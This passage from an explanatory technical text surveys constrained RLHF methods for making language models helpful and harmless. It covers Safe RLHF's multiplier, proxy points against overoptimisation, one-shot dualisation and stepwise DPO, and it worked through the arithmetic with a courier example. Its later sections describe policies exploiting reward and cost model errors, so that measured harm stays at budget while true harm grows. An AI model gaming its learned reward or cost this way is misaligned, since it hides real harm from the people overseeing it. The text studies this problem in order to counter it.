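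Workers labelled 53.08 per cent of the original model's responses to the evaluation prompts as harmful, and 2.45 per cent of the final model's. When people compared the models' responses, the final model's Elo rating, a score based on wins and losses, was 364 points higher for helpfulness and 238 points higher for harmlessness, equivalent to win rates of about 89 and 80 per cent against the original. The improvement cannot be attributed to the multiplier alone, because each round also added new prompts and labels, and there was no three-round comparison with another training algorithm.

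Dai and colleagues better isolated the multiplier's effect by training models with fixed weights, on r − νc with ν set to 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 and 100. Weights of 0.5 or less and of 5 or more improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 balanced the two better, but GPT-4 judged that they improved on the original model less than Safe RLHF did.

In theory, a well-chosen fixed weight should do equally well here, because the drift penalty removes the tie that makes fixed weights fail in the courier's problem. The advantage may therefore come from what happens during training, as it seemed to in Spoor and colleagues' navigation tests. It may also reflect differences between GPT-4's judgements and the learned reward and cost.

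### Keeping each reward within its useful range

A reward model is only a substitute for human judgement. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) describes overoptimisation, in which a policy trains against a reward model for a long time and the learned reward usually keeps rising, while the true reward rises only at first and then often falls.

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023) used multipliers to stop training at the right point for each reward. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, to continue everyday conversations. One reward measured how closely the reply matched the wording of a human reply, and the other measured whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question. They averaged several other measures of text quality and diversity in place of human ratings.

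When either reward was maximised alone, the evaluation score rose and then fell. The reward level at the peak is called the proxy point. Because the two rewards are correlated, the best pair of levels differs from the two separate proxy points. This pair was found by fitting a surface to the evaluation scores from several runs and taking its highest point.

Their most successful method then solves

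minimise KL(π ‖ π_ref), subject to J_i(π) = θ_i for each reward i,

where J_i is the average of reward i and θ_i its proxy point. An equality constraint lets the multiplier become negative. If a reward goes past its proxy point, its multiplier falls until the policy has an incentive to bring that reward down again. A version that only required each reward to be at least θ_i let the intent reward keep rising, and ended with a slightly lower evaluation score.

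Both versions beat PPO with fixed weights, even though the researchers chose those weights from ten trial runs, the same number they used to find the proxy points. The equality version was also more stable than PPO when both trained for three times as long. Setting the targets 10 per cent too low made the score level off early, and setting them 10 per cent too high caused overoptimisation again.

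The method needs some access to the true measure of quality to find the proxy points. Moskovitz and colleagues reduced the computation required by searching for these points within a single training run of 256,000 steps, twice the normal length. The experiments are a limited test of RLHF because they used one small model, no human ratings, and two rewards that did not come from human preferences. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapted the method to a reward model built from a language model, as a baseline for its own approach.

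### Finding the multiplier before training

Both methods adjust their multipliers while training the language model. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2024) shows that the drift penalty makes adjusting them during training unnecessary if the policy can be any distribution over responses.

For a single prompt, let s(y) = r(y) − λ(c(y) − b) be the weighted score of a response. Define a new policy

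π_λ(y) = π_ref(y) exp(s(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the average of exp(s(y)/β) over the reference model's responses, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives

s(y) = β log(π_λ(y) / π_ref(y)) + β log Z.

Substituting this into the training objective gives, for any policy π,

E_π[s(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π_λ).

A KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two policies are the same. So π_λ is the unique best policy, and the highest value of the objective is β log Z. Averaging over prompts gives the dual function:

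D(λ) = β E_x[ log E_{y ∼ π_ref}[ exp((r(x, y) − λ(c(x, y) − b)) / β) ] ].

This formula uses only responses from the reference model, which do not depend on λ. A program can therefore sample responses once, score them with the reward and cost models, and calculate D(λ) for any λ. It then minimises this convex function, which has only one variable per constraint, and trains the language model once with the resulting λ.

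Suppose the courier's reference policy takes the short route 80 per cent of the time, and β = 1. The ratio of short to long routes under the best policy is then

p / (1 − p) = 4 exp(4 − 0.5λ).

The budget requires p = 0.4, which gives λ = 11.58. The courier can calculate this from old delivery records without trying any new policy. The multiplier is higher than 8 because it also has to offset the penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

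Huang and colleagues sampled 128 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from the same Alpaca model and scored them with the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF. They expressed the budget as a required improvement in average safety over the reference model. For each of eight requirements between −1.4 and 5.4, they found the multiplier and trained a model with it. The predicted safety improvements agreed well with the measured ones. In comparisons judged by GPT-4 Turbo, their models balanced helpfulness and safety better than the other methods tested, including the first-round Safe RLHF model.

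The samples may miss responses that matter. If the reference model gives a safe answer to some prompt only once in 1,000 attempts, a set of 128 samples will contain no such answer 88 per cent of the time. A small β makes the estimate noisier. At β = 0.1, the value used in some of the tests, a response whose weighted score is 1 higher than another's gets about 22,000 times the weight. The estimate for a prompt may then depend on only one or two of its 128 responses.

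### Aligning in two steps

The closed form also lets a designer train for reward and safety separately. Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, use the fact that the exponential of a sum is a product:

π_λ(y) ∝ [π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)] × exp(−λc(y)/β).

The part in square brackets is, up to a constant, the best policy for reward alone. So a designer can fine-tune for helpfulness with a drift penalty of β, then use the result as the new reference model and fine-tune it for safety with a penalty of β/λ. In theory, doing the safety step first gives the same policy.

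Each step can use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on human comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO turns the closed form around to express the reward through the policy:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + a term that depends only on x.

Comparing two responses to the same prompt cancels the last term, so the program can fit the policy to human preferences directly. The two steps can also use different data. Another algorithm, KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimisation), needs only a good-or-bad label for each response.

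Splitting the training does not determine λ. Wachi and colleagues tried a range of values for β/λ. They also tried a shortcut that averages the parameters of two models, one trained for reward alone and one trained with a large λ. Averaging can produce a policy for an intermediate λ, but not a mixture policy. In the courier example, the logarithm of p / (1 − p) is 5.39 − 0.5λ. If this is the policy's only parameter, averaging its values at λ = 0 and λ = 20, with a weight of 0.579 on the second, gives exactly the policy for λ = 11.58. A neural network is not linear in this way, so the shortcut is only approximate.

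Wachi and colleagues also used Alpaca-7B, with GPT-4 as the judge. They tested helpfulness on 129 ordinary prompts and safety on 83 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. Training with DPO for helpfulness and then for safety beat Safe RLHF on both measures. With only 83 safety prompts, though, a win rate of 80 per cent has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. Using KTO for the safety step worked much worse. Reversing the order of the steps sometimes changed the result, which the theory does not predict.

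The choice of prompts also matters. The Safe RLHF study used the same provocative prompts to judge both helpfulness and safety. When Wachi and colleagues did the same in early experiments, GPT-4 rated some safety-trained models as more helpful than the researchers did, so they switched to ordinary prompts for judging helpfulness.

### Correcting the multiplier with the trained model

The one-shot formula describes the ideal policy, but fine-tuning may not reach it. Suppose the courier's training produces only 80 per cent of the intended change in log(p / (1 − p)). With λ = 11.58, the courier then takes the short route 49 per cent of the time instead of 40, and expected damage is 0.244, over the budget of 0.2. A program cannot detect this error from the old records, but if it measures the trained policy, it can raise λ to 12.48, which brings expected damage back to 0.2.

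*Alignment of large language models with constrained learning* (2025) argues that primal-dual methods often fail to converge and that one-shot methods are not optimal for the policies a language model can represent. It therefore returns to dual descent, with the language model's parameters defining the policy. This requires more training, which the one-shot method was designed to avoid.

| Method | How it chooses λ | Language-model training |
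|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Updates it during training | One PPO run in each round |
| One-shot dualisation | Minimises the dual function on stored responses | One run |
| Stepwise alignment | The designer tries several values | One run for reward, then one for each value |
| Iterative dual method | Updates it after each Lagrangian maximisation | A new maximisation for each λ |

DPO can also work inside the loop, as in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), which applied it repeatedly while adjusting the multiplier. Du, Kong and Srikant (2025), in *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment*, reduce the memory this kind of training needs. They first train one model on the reward preferences, then use it to supply the reward information while training a second model under the constraint. Other methods either train three models or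 need to know something about the optimal solution in advance. Du and colleagues also prove bounds on lost reward and constraint violation.

*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (2026) applies the optimistic gradient method to language models to obtain a guarantee for the final policy instead of an average. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the adaptive multiplier with a fixed penalty. All these methods start from an average-cost constraint like the one in Safe RLHF. The experiments with Safe RLHF, one-shot dualisation and stepwise alignment used 7-billion-parameter models, and Wachi and colleagues leave open whether their method works on much larger ones.

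### Measured harm and actual harm

The main objection to all this work is that the budget limits the cost model's output rather than harm itself. Safe RLHF reports the learned models' accuracy on test data from each round.

| Task | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model: choosing the more helpful response | 78.1% | 75.7% | 77.3% |
| Cost model: choosing the more harmful response | 74.5% | 76.1% | 74.2% |
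| Cost model: telling safe from unsafe | 95.6% | 84.5% | 85.9% |

Some of these errors are unavoidable, since the workers often disagreed with each other. But a model that is right 85 per cent of the time cannot confirm that harm is rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 responses are harmful and the cost model is 85 per cent accurate on both harmful and harmless responses. It flags 17 of the harmful responses and 147 of the 980 harmless ones, so about nine in ten flagged responses are false alarms.

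Training can make the cost model's errors worse, because the policy can earn more reward where the model underestimates harm. Suppose one parcel in ten is fragile in a way that the courier's damage model does not capture, so the model predicts no damage to it on either route. If the courier takes the short route 40 per cent of the time with every parcel, the true damage is 0.2, but the model predicts 0.18. After training against the model, the courier always takes the short route with these fragile parcels and takes it about 44 per cent of the time with the others. The predicted damage is now 0.2 and the true damage is 0.25, so the error has grown from 0.02 to 0.05. The outer loop does not change λ, because the predicted damage is exactly at the limit.

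The drift penalty limits this effect but does not remove it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) notes that RLHF keeps using the reward model to score new responses, which may be unlike its training data, and that the KL penalty alone has not prevented policies from exploiting the reward model's errors. A learned cost has the same problem.

Huang and colleagues prove that the lost reward and the constraint violation grow at most in proportion to the errors of the reward and cost models. However, they measure those errors on the reference model's responses and state the bound without its constants. The constants could be large, because the trained policy may produce some responses thousands of times as often as the reference model does.

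The bounds of Wachi and colleagues show this dependence in the factor exp(2Γ/β), where Γ combines the uncertainty of the reward and cost models with the error in λ. At β = 0.1, the factor is about 7 for Γ = 0.1 and about 22,000 for Γ = 0.5.

The best evidence against the objection comes from Safe RLHF's human labels. Workers, not the cost model, found that the share of harmful responses had fallen to 2.45 per cent, so training against the learned cost did reduce harm as people judged it. New labels in every round probably helped by letting the cost model learn from the latest policy's responses. But the figure applies to single-turn conversations on a particular set of prompts, and people with other intentions may find different prompts.

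Some later methods make the constraint stricter. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes HC-RLHF, which replaces the average-cost limit with a high-confidence guarantee, and RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs. The paper's own method leaves the language model unchanged and trades off reward against cost when the model generates text. A stricter limit can stop harmless responses from offsetting harmful ones, but it does not correct a cost model that scores harmful responses as safe.

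Other remedies address the learned models. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* summarises work which found that larger reward models and more training data reduce overoptimisation. Another approach subtracts a penalty from the predicted reward when the model is uncertain. The equivalent for a cost model is to add the uncertainty to the predicted cost, as CAP does for physical tasks. Both methods help only if the model is uncertain about the responses it misjudges. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore recommends testing the final system with new human judgements and adversarial prompts, however good its learned scores are.
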